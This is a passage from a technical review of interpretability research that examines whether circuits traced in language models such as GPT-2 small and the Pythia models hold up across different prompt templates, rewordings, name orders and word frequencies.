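| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
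| Adjective on the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective on the second noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives on the second noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb at the end | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

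Moving the subject or lengthening the phrase made little difference. The circuit scored 82% with new subject nouns and 85% with new verbs. It also worked on other sentence structures, scoring 89% on sentences like "The guard that liked the doctor" and 80% on sentences like "The guard that the doctor liked".

On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the figure was 82%. Most of these sentences begin much like the original template ("The origins of Imagism are"), so they test new words and longer phrases more than new sentence structures.

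When the prompt ends in an adverb, the patch only reduces the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still prefers the original verb form. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase, but that can't be the whole explanation because the circuit also works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. The earlier parts of the circuit may still work when the prompt ends in an adverb, with different neurons carrying out the last step. Yao and colleagues propose testing this by holding the earlier parts fixed and searching for new neurons at the end.

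Transfer can also depend on direction, which a test in only one direction would miss. Activations from the three longer templates control the verb well after a bare "The guard", with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%. Activations from the bare phrase control the verb in the longer templates much less well, at 53% to 59%, possibly because the subject of the bare phrase is also its last word, so the circuit doesn't need to move information between positions.

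Because the rest of the model stays intact, S2 Hacking can't inflate these scores. But the test is also less demanding, since it shows that the circuit strongly controls the choice of verb, not that it contains everything the model uses. Yao and colleagues don't regard the circuit as complete, and they report that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

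### When the model itself fails on the new format

Pythia-1B handles agreement well on all these templates. A format change that makes the model fail is a harder case. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

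For each model, the circuit was the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores on the problems in digits. The contribution of those same neurons to the model's answer was then measured on each worded problem. When the contribution was low, the answer was almost always wrong, and when it was high, the answer was more often right but still far from certain to be. The circuit's contribution therefore predicts failure more reliably than success.

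Exact patching supported this. De Varda and colleagues swapped the plus and minus signs in each problem, ran the model on the result, and patched in the circuit's activations from the original problem. The patch tended to restore more of the original preference on problems the model solved than on problems it failed. This was true in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the relationship was much stronger than for randomly chosen neurons.

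Contribution predicted correctness only modestly, however. The median correlation between them was 0.38 in English, or about 14% of the variance, and it was lower in Spanish and Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well in English and better in the other two languages. A circuit found only from problems that this model got wrong predicted little or nothing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, had already linked the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks to how well the model generalises. De Varda and colleagues extend the link to individual problems, but say they have no theory of why it holds.

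### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can misrepresent the model even on the templates it came from. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A "circuit" that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time and explain none of its errors.

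Under mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Its average faithfulness was 0.956. The best of three automated methods found a circuit with a fifth of the model's edges that reproduced 41.7% of the errors. There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer and does the task better than the model, as on DoubleIO prompts.

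Errors are often close calls that a small distortion could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally small margin. Matching the margins made little difference for the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. It made a large difference on some multiple-choice science questions, where one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers, but on only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of the errors. That circuit is unreliable on close calls whether or not the model's answer is correct.

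The model errors that the IOI circuit fails to reproduce have identifiable causes. Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors.

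Zhang and colleagues expanded the original circuit by restoring, among other things, information about the object being given. A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model completes with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". When they replaced the object information in the expanded circuit with that from a prompt about a snack, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object should be irrelevant to the procedure that the original circuit supposedly carries out.

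### The worst prompts

An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), had suggested that the object matters. It looked for the prompts on which circuits differ most from the full model, as measured by KL divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Across a million pairs of clean and corrupted IOI prompts, matched as in the original dataset, the average divergence was 0.59 and the maximum was 8.83.

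The worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob" with great confidence. The object was a kiss or a necklace in seven of the ten worst cases, although the dataset had eight possible objects. A good average can hide failures like this one, where the circuit is wrong and the model is right, as well as the reverse, which Zhang and colleagues studied.

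Some circuits pass this test. The Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small had an average divergence of 0.08 and a maximum of only 0.60. Its top prediction was a valid later year even in the ten worst cases.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. To find an upper bound on the divergence for 99% of prompts, a researcher can use the 99.5th percentile of a sample, since the sample's 99th percentile might be too low by chance. With 1,049 independent random prompts, this bound holds with 95% probability. Covering 99.9% of prompts with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin between the two percentiles requires 31,236 prompts. Neither calculation limits how large the divergence can be on the remaining prompts, and neither applies to prompts that the generator would never produce, such as those with a ninth object.

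### Proofs over a neighbourhood

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs and leave no exceptions. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to find circuits with such proofs. They start with an input x and consider every input z within a small distance ε of it. If f(z) is the model's output and c(z) is the circuit's, with the rest of the model held at fixed values, then the guarantee is

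‖c(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the largest difference that the researcher will tolerate. To prove this, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then calculates bounds on how far apart the two outputs can get. The search removes a component only if the guarantee still holds without it.

The experiments used small image classifiers and compared the new method with an ordinary search that checks only sampled inputs. Every circuit from the new method had the guarantee. The table shows how many circuits from the ordinary search also had it. Components are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

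| Images | Ordinary circuits that satisfy the guarantee | Average components, ordinary and proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 180 seconds |

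The proved circuits are only slightly larger than those the ordinary search finds, but they take longer to find, since the ordinary search takes less than a second. Hadad and colleagues also prove a second kind of guarantee, in which the input stays fixed and the activations outside the circuit vary over a continuous range. Both kinds concern the circuit's function, whereas *Certified Circuits* guarantees its structure, meaning that the search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

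These proofs don't extend easily to reworded sentences. Slightly changing the brightness of a few pixels produces another image, so even a small neighbourhood of an image contains many other images. A language model has one fixed encoding for each token, and no other token's encoding is very close to that of "Mary", so a small enough neighbourhood of a prompt contains no other prompt. A neighbourhood large enough to include other names would also include countless points that correspond to no text, and the proof would have to hold at all of them. Adding a word changes the number of tokens, which puts the new sentence outside a neighbourhood of any size. Verifiers also can't yet handle the largest models.

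For a single template, a researcher could be certain how well a circuit matches the model by testing every prompt. An IOI template with 100 names, eight objects and one place produces 100 × 99 × 8 = 79,200 prompts, few enough to run both the circuit and GPT-2 small on all of them. The result would hold only for that template and those words.

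## Do models use different circuits for different wordings of the same task?

Testing a circuit on a new wording shows whether it transfers, but not what the model does instead if it fails. To find that out, researchers trace a new circuit for each wording and compare them. Researchers who trace circuits from single prompts have found distinct groups of circuits for different wordings, but averaging over many prompts has mostly shown that light rewording changes the circuit little.

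### Tracing a circuit from a single prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from one forward pass, without a corrupted prompt or patching. It works backwards from the answer to find what caused each attention head to attend where it did.

An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens it could link. If x_d is the residual stream at the destination (the token that receives information) and x_s is the stream at the source (the token that supplies it), then

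score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate terms, which gives

score = σ₁(x_d · u₁)(v₁ · x_s) + σ₂(x_d · u₂)(v₂ · x_s) + …

Each term works like a channel, adding to the score when the destination's stream points along u and the source's stream points along the matching v. Earlier components write to both streams, so they can influence the head through any of its channels. A signal is what a component writes into a channel. The method has four steps.

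1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, list the candidate signals at the destination and the source. Every pairing of an earlier component with a channel is a candidate.
3. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the head's attention, then remove the largest ones in turn until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
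4. Repeat the procedure for the attention heads that sent those signals, until none remain.

The third step depends on softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect these weights. Suppose a head gives scores of 3 to "Mary", 1 to "John" and 0 to "When", so "Mary" gets 84% of the attention. If one signal added 2 to the score for "Mary" alone, removing that signal would cut the token's share to 42%. Removing a signal that added 2 to all three scores would leave the attention unchanged. An earlier version of the method used only raw scores, so it could include signals that had no effect on attention. Accounting for softmax and defining signals more narrowly reduced the average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small from 639 edges to 154.

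ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so its circuits are incomplete by design. Franco and colleagues also choose the threshold by a rule of thumb.

### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues used 15 wordings and two name orders for their IOI prompts. The right answer comes first in one order ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") and second in the other ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by their Jaccard index.

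The comparison counted an edge as shared only if it used the same channels in both circuits, which is a stricter test than comparing edges alone. Suppose two circuits have the same ten edges, but five of those edges use different channels in the two circuits. The index is 1 for edges alone, but 5/15, or 0.33, for edges with their channels.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, with no obvious subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. A researcher who varied only the wording would conclude that IOI circuits are stable if they tested GPT-2 small, but unstable if they tested Pythia-160M.

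Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit from each of the two groups in GPT-2 small and compared the signals that reach each head. Many heads receive similar signals in both circuits. The main exception is Name Mover Head 9.9, which receives signals at the final word "to" that point in partly opposite directions in the two circuits (their cosine similarity is negative).

In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. On prompts like this, four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the right name comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

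The descriptions of these signals, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive, are less certain than the finding that the signals differ. A language model wrote each description from text that strongly activated the signal, and a check then tested whether the description fitted such text better than random text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model.

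*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) had earlier found much the same thing with a different method. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to compare one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small with a copy in which the first two names were swapped. The important heads were the same, but the features were completely different. The model relied on a feature that marks a name after "and" when "Mary" came second, and on one that seems to mark the main topic of a text when "Mary" came first.

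Ge and colleagues call their account non-rigorous, and it covers only one prompt for each name order. But a name after "and" is also the second item in a pair, so both studies identify nearly the same cue. The repetition of "John" still matters in Ge and colleagues' account, because it suppresses the search for a name after "and" when "Mary" comes first. The original explanation of IOI, in which the model rules out the repeated name, may therefore be correct but not detailed enough to show how the two orders differ.

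Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with a multilingual model called mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so name order mattered more than language, even though translating a prompt changes nearly every word. Circuits also differed more between less closely related languages. The correlation between circuit difference and a measure of grammatical distance was 0.83, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

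### Template groups with almost no overlap

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division between templates for subject–verb agreement. They used CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG, to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also varied by template on IOI and Greater-Than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

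The large gap between same-template and cross-template overlap must come from the templates. Scores from a single prompt are noisy, but that noise would also reduce the overlap between prompts from the same template.

Wu and colleagues draw a broad conclusion. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Models use different circuits for different templates.
2. A task can take an unlimited number of templates, so nobody can examine them all.
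3. It may therefore be impossible to find a circuit that explains a whole task.
4. Changing a known circuit may therefore fail to control the model on templates that nobody has examined.

The evidence for the starting claim is good, at least for edges in these two small models. But a circuit found on one template can still work on others. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B kept a sufficiency of 80% or more on most of their new templates. Circuits with different edges can also perform the same function.

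The argument is weakest where it infers from unlimited templates that there is no complete circuit, because an unlimited number of templates could share a few circuits. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small needed only two groups, and so did the 30 combinations of wording and name order in IOI. In each case, a researcher could describe both circuits and say when the model uses each. The results for Pythia-160M are less encouraging, because a model whose circuits are grouped by wording may need another circuit for a new wording.

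What matters is how often a new template needs a new circuit, and researchers can estimate this without examining every template. Suppose they fix a set of circuits and then test n further templates, chosen at random from those people actually use. If the circuits work on all of them, then with 95% confidence the share of templates on which they fail is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 18% for 15 templates and 1% for 300. Choosing templates at random is hard because researchers usually write their own, and one person's templates tend to resemble each other.

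The claim about control has some direct support. In one example, Wu and colleagues patched in a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the model shifted towards singular verbs. This shows that such failures happen, but not that they are common. Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between template circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention. Testing the intervention itself on new templates would be more informative, because overlap is only loosely related to function.

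They also argue that separate circuits are a sign of limited intelligence, because people can solve each of these tasks with one procedure, and a model that uses several has not learned the shortest solution. The IOI results suggest a milder interpretation. The same Name Mover Head copies the name in both orders, but earlier heads direct its attention differently. Some of the duplication may therefore be in how the model processes the prompt, with a shared final step.

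Franco and colleagues study each prompt's circuit separately, then look for groups. Wu and colleagues instead suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a complete circuit by definition, but the tasks might not match the ones people care about. For example, "subject–verb agreement" would become at least two tasks in GPT-2 small.

### Do sparser models merge their circuits?

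If separate circuits are a defect of current models, a different kind of training might remove them. Earlier work had shown that sparse models, which have most of their weights fixed at zero, have smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits shrink because a sparse model lacks the capacity for a separate circuit for each template and has to merge them. They tested this on existing sparse models trained on computer code, using one task about single and double quotation marks and another about the keywords "else" and "elif".

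The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose substantially as the number of nonzero weights fell, as it would if the circuits were merging. But the overlap between the two tasks also rose, by about as much as the overlap between templates for the quotation-mark task.

The comparison between tasks matters because sparsity could increase overlap even if circuits don't merge. If a model has fewer usable edges, circuits will share more of them by chance. Two random circuits of 100 edges share almost nothing in GPT-2 small, but if both were drawn from only 200 edges, they would share about 50 and have a Jaccard index of 0.33. Wu and colleagues consider another explanation, that the same parts may be used for several unrelated tasks. In that case, changing one circuit would be more likely to disturb another task.

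Despite this result, some of the extra overlap between templates could still come from merging. A clearer test would be to train models in which overlap between templates rises much more than overlap between tasks.

### When rewording changes little

The evidence against template-specific circuits comes from studies that average over many prompts. In one, by Méloux and colleagues, the circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799 under paraphrasing and 0.561 under the bootstrap. On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than either kind of resampling did, although Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits.

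The bootstrap and paraphrase averages are not directly comparable because only the bootstrap average includes agreement. The table shows the five combinations of task and model with results for all three tests.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
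| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On matched combinations, the gap between paraphrasing and the bootstrap is even wider. But the bootstrap may have started from a different set of prompts, so this gap doesn't show that rewording a prompt matters less than redrawing the sample. The new datasets are a better comparison. Relative to them, paraphrasing had no extra effect on IOI, and the two Greater-Than results were in opposite directions.

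*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* covers much larger models and a more practical task, in which a language model acts as a judge by grading text, such as rating how grammatical a sentence is. The study traced circuits for three kinds of judgment with two levels of rewording. The lighter rewording changes only the instruction. For example, a question about how acceptable a sentence's grammar is on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a command to rate it on that scale. The stronger rewording also rephrases the question and renames the labels in the prompt, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:".

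To measure how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same, the study split each dataset at random into two halves, found a circuit with each half and compared the two circuits, repeating this ten times. It treats this split-half overlap as a practical ceiling for the overlap between wordings. It also measured the overlap between random sets of edges as the chance level.

Qwen2.5-7B's 200-edge circuit for judging whether one statement follows from another had a Jaccard index of 0.749 with the circuit for a lightly reworded instruction. Circuits found from two halves of the same data had an index of 0.65 to 0.70 (the split-half ceiling), and chance was below 0.05. The study concludes that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The table gives all the comparisons for 100-edge circuits, where chance was below 0.07.

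| Model | Judgment | Split halves | Reworded instruction | New labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entailment | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Entailment | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Mean | | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

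The conclusion holds on average but not in every case. For similarity judgments, light rewording lowered the index well below the split-half figure in both models. For two other combinations, the index was higher than the split-half figure, which was supposed to be its ceiling.

Those two cases are possible because split-half overlap isn't a true upper limit. The halves contain different examples, and each has only half the data. The original and reworded prompts contain the same examples, so much of the sampling error should affect both circuits in the same way. If the wording had no effect, the circuits' overlap index would be 1. An index equal to the split-half figure therefore means that rewording changes the circuit about as much as switching to a different small sample.

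Renaming the labels had a much larger effect, reducing the mean index to 0.42. The study reports an overlap of 0.24 to 0.49 between circuits for different kinds of judgment, and five of the six values in the last column are in that range. By this measure, renaming a few labels can change a circuit about as much as switching to a new task. Components were more stable than edges. With 100 edges, the mean index for components was 0.69 after light rewording and 0.58 after the stronger version.

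Changing the required answer format also changes part of the circuit. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. For grammar judgments, its rating circuit and its yes-or-no circuit shared only 3 of the 17 attention heads found in either. For similarity judgments, they shared 10 of 25. The study argues that the shared part makes the judgment and the other parts put it in the required format.

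### Why the results differ

Averaging edge scores across prompts can hide differences between wordings. Suppose a model uses 50 edges for one wording and 50 different edges for another. Circuits found from single prompts then have an overlap index of 0 across the two wordings. But if a researcher builds two datasets, each with equal numbers of both wordings, and keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges from each, both circuits contain the same 100 edges and the index is 1. Averaged circuits can therefore have a high index even when the model uses a separate circuit for each wording, as long as the datasets contain similar mixtures of wordings.

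This could explain some of the stability that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing, if their datasets mixed several wordings. It doesn't explain the judge results as easily, because that study compared one instruction with another.

Averaging over paraphrases can also be useful, because it should cancel some of the noise in single-prompt scores. Franco and colleagues describe a method by Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez (2025) that finds a circuit for a single query by combining EAP-IG results over paraphrases of it. But the method depends on the model using the same circuit for the paraphrases as for the original query. If the model uses different circuits for different groups of wordings, as Pythia-160M does on IOI, the result could be a mixture that doesn't match any of them.

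Whether two wordings appear to use the same circuit also depends on whether researchers compare components or the interactions between them. In GPT-2 small, changing the order of names in the prompt leaves the important heads the same but changes the signals between them, so researchers would find one circuit if they compared heads and two if they compared signals. Judge circuits also overlapped more in their components than in their edges. Researchers who claim that a circuit survives rewording should specify which they compared.

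The number of words a paraphrase changes is a poor guide to how much the circuit will change, because paraphrases also differ in what they change. Rewording an instruction about grammar doesn't change the sentence being judged, while renaming that sentence's label changes a token that may help attention heads find it. Swapping two names changes only their order, but it can make a cue useless.

Finally, the baseline depends on the model. The split-half index for judgments of grammar was 0.76 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.34 in Gemma-3-27B, so an index of 0.45 after rewording would be a large drop for Qwen but no drop for Gemma. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that the larger Gemma model has several equivalent routes, and that different ones show up in each half of the data. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues propose, can't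 distinguish such a model from one whose circuits change with the wording.

### Consistency as a property of the model

A change in the circuit makes a model harder to explain, but Sun also treats it as information about how well the model has learned a task. A model that has learned to add should use the same procedure for short and long numbers. If it uses a different procedure for each length, it will eventually be given numbers of a length it has no procedure for.

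Sun's measure avoids the cutoff that makes ordinary circuits unstable. Sun scores each edge by the average change in the model's performance when that edge is removed. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, ranks all the edges by score within each subtask, and calculates the rank correlation between subtasks. The correlation is 1 if two subtasks rank the edges identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between randomly chosen subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the lowest average.

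Sun tested addition in Gemma-2 2B, varying the length of each number from one to eight digits to get 64 subtasks. When circuits needed a correlation of 0.6 to count as similar, the subtasks formed roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different family from sums with a longer second number. The model was also generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order doesn't change the sum. When the threshold was 0.4, all 64 subtasks belonged to one family, so the number of circuits a model appears to have depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

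A circuit should sometimes change when the prompt does. Sun also studied how phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluates logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change its value, but the model's circuits changed, its accuracy fell by 40%, and its answers often flipped. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value. The circuits changed there too, as they should, and the model's accuracy held up much better. To interpret a change in the circuit, a researcher has to know whether the change in the prompt should matter. The separate IOI circuits for the two name orders are therefore not necessarily a flaw, because the correct name is in a different place in each order.

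The rank correlation gives equal weight to each of Gemma-2 2B's more than 79,000 edges. Most of them probably have little effect on any one task, so noise in their rankings could lower the correlation even if the important edges stay the same. However, Sun found that the 200 highest-scoring components overlapped heavily within a family, which suggests that the families are not just a product of this noise.

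In the last experiment, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sports were plausible. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy and circuit stability. The subtasks were random divisions of one dataset, so, as Sun acknowledges, the experiment measured how much circuits vary between samples, not between kinds of question. Sun calls this evidence preliminary. The three experiments show that greater circuit stability accompanies better performance in a few models and tasks, but not that making a circuit more stable would make the model generalise better.

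## When a change of words or positions yields a different circuit, has the mechanism changed?

Changing the words in a prompt can lead researchers to find a different circuit for three reasons. The difference may be sampling noise, the model may contain several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well, or the model may compute the answer differently. Makou and colleagues tried to tell these apart in their copying experiment by varying only how common the words in the prompt were. Their results suggest that the model used much the same mechanism throughout, even though the circuits differed.

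### Copying common and rare words

The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt has five source words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the five source words again. The model should continue with the target, because it followed the source words the first time. The rule is the same whichever words appear.

Makou and colleagues sorted words into four frequency bands, centred on roughly 2, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens of the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. They drew a fifth set, the control, from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

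They found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that corrupts each edge in turn and drops it if the output changes by less than a threshold. They ran it on three fresh samples from each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits and their average accuracy on held-out prompts.

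| Model | Overlap, same set | Overlap, different sets | Accuracy on own set | Accuracy on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 41.7% | 39.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93.1% | 90.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 87.9% | 85.6% |

Circuits from the same set overlapped slightly more than circuits from different sets. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges the search selects. But most of the variation appears even when frequency stays the same.

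Overlap was also lower in the larger models, but this is hard to interpret. Each search used 256 prompts in the two smallest models and only 64 in Pythia-1.4B, so sampling noise was probably greater there.

### The transfer matrix

The accuracy figures come from a transfer matrix, a table of how well each circuit works on each kind of prompt.

1. Run each of the five circuits from one sample on held-out prompts from all five sets. Each row of the matrix is a circuit, and each column is a set of test prompts.
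2. Within each column, compare the circuit that came from that set with the average of the other four.
3. Average these differences over the columns and the three samples.

Within a column, where every circuit is tested on the same set of words, the set's own circuit scores only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the others. Comparing scores along a row, where the same circuits are tested on different sets, would be misleading because rare words are harder. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the most common words would seem specialised, because they scored 91.9% on their own band and 77.5% on the other sets, but circuits from the rarest words scored 79.9% on their own band and 91.3% elsewhere.

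This average hides a larger loss in one direction. Pythia-1.4B's circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% when tested on the two rarer bands, while each rarer band's own circuits averaged about 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands showed no such loss on the more common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for the rarest words had about a quarter more edges than those for the most common words. Rare words may need additional parts of the same mechanism that the smaller circuits leave out.

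Makou and colleagues also tested what the edges that differ between circuits do. They started with the edges shared by all five sets' circuits, added more edges from one set's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose on every set. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the set that supplied the edges and by 73.3 points on the others. In every model, the gain on the other sets was at least 81% of the gain on the set that supplied the edges. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

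The gains match the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuits, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the core, including those that several sets share. The paper, however, describes the added edges as specific to one band. Other results show more directly that edges unique to one set matter little. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three samples from their set. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in the circuits of at least three of the five sets were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits.

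Some specialisation could still exist. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-set advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss smaller ones. It found statistically significant advantages in all five models, but Makou and colleagues think these are an artefact of filling the edges outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts, because the advantages vanished when they used zeros instead.

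This argument is weak for the three largest models, whose circuits barely work with zeros. When average values replaced the zeros, the own-set advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, but it varied too much to be significant.

Circuits from different sets can have similar accuracy but fail on different prompts. After correcting for chance, their agreement about which prompts they got right was only 0.15 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

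### Swapping activations between bands

A swap test checks whether the model represents its answer the same way for common and rare words. It uses the whole model, so it doesn't depend on any circuit search.

1. Run the model on a prompt of rare words and save the residual stream at the last position, at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on a prompt of common words with a different target.
3. At the same layer and position, overwrite the activations with the saved ones and let the later layers recompute.
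4. Count a success if the model now outputs the target from the rare-word prompt.

Makou and colleagues made these swaps between every pair of bands, in both directions, and between prompts from the same band. In the four larger models, swaps between bands succeeded 96% to 98.5% of the time at the best layer, and the success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps at the first three layers never worked, so success depends on where the model holds the answer.

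However, the swaps worked best at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the model has nearly finished its computation. A swap this late would succeed even if two different mechanisms had produced the answers, as long as both wrote them in the same format. The test therefore shows that the last layers treat the answers alike, but not that earlier layers computed them in the same way.

Makou and colleagues did find one difference in the earlier processing. When they decoded the model's provisional prediction after each layer, it settled later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, than for common words, at 61% to 72%. In Pythia-1.4B the delay was about seven layers. They could not identify what caused the delay.

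### Would these tests detect a second mechanism?

To find out, Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two mechanisms. Each prompt starts with one of two cues. Under one cue, the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the final token. Under the other, it should ignore the earlier tokens and answer from a table memorised in training.

Seven of ten small transformers learned both the copying rule and the memorised answers in training. In six of these seven, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. These tests, run before any circuit search, established that the two rules used different components in those six models.

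The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits found from different samples of the same rule. A circuit worked almost perfectly on new samples of its own rule but scored 57.7% on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give about 50%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a clean split between mechanisms. This experiment doesn't cover pretrained models in which two mechanisms overlap, which would be a harder case.

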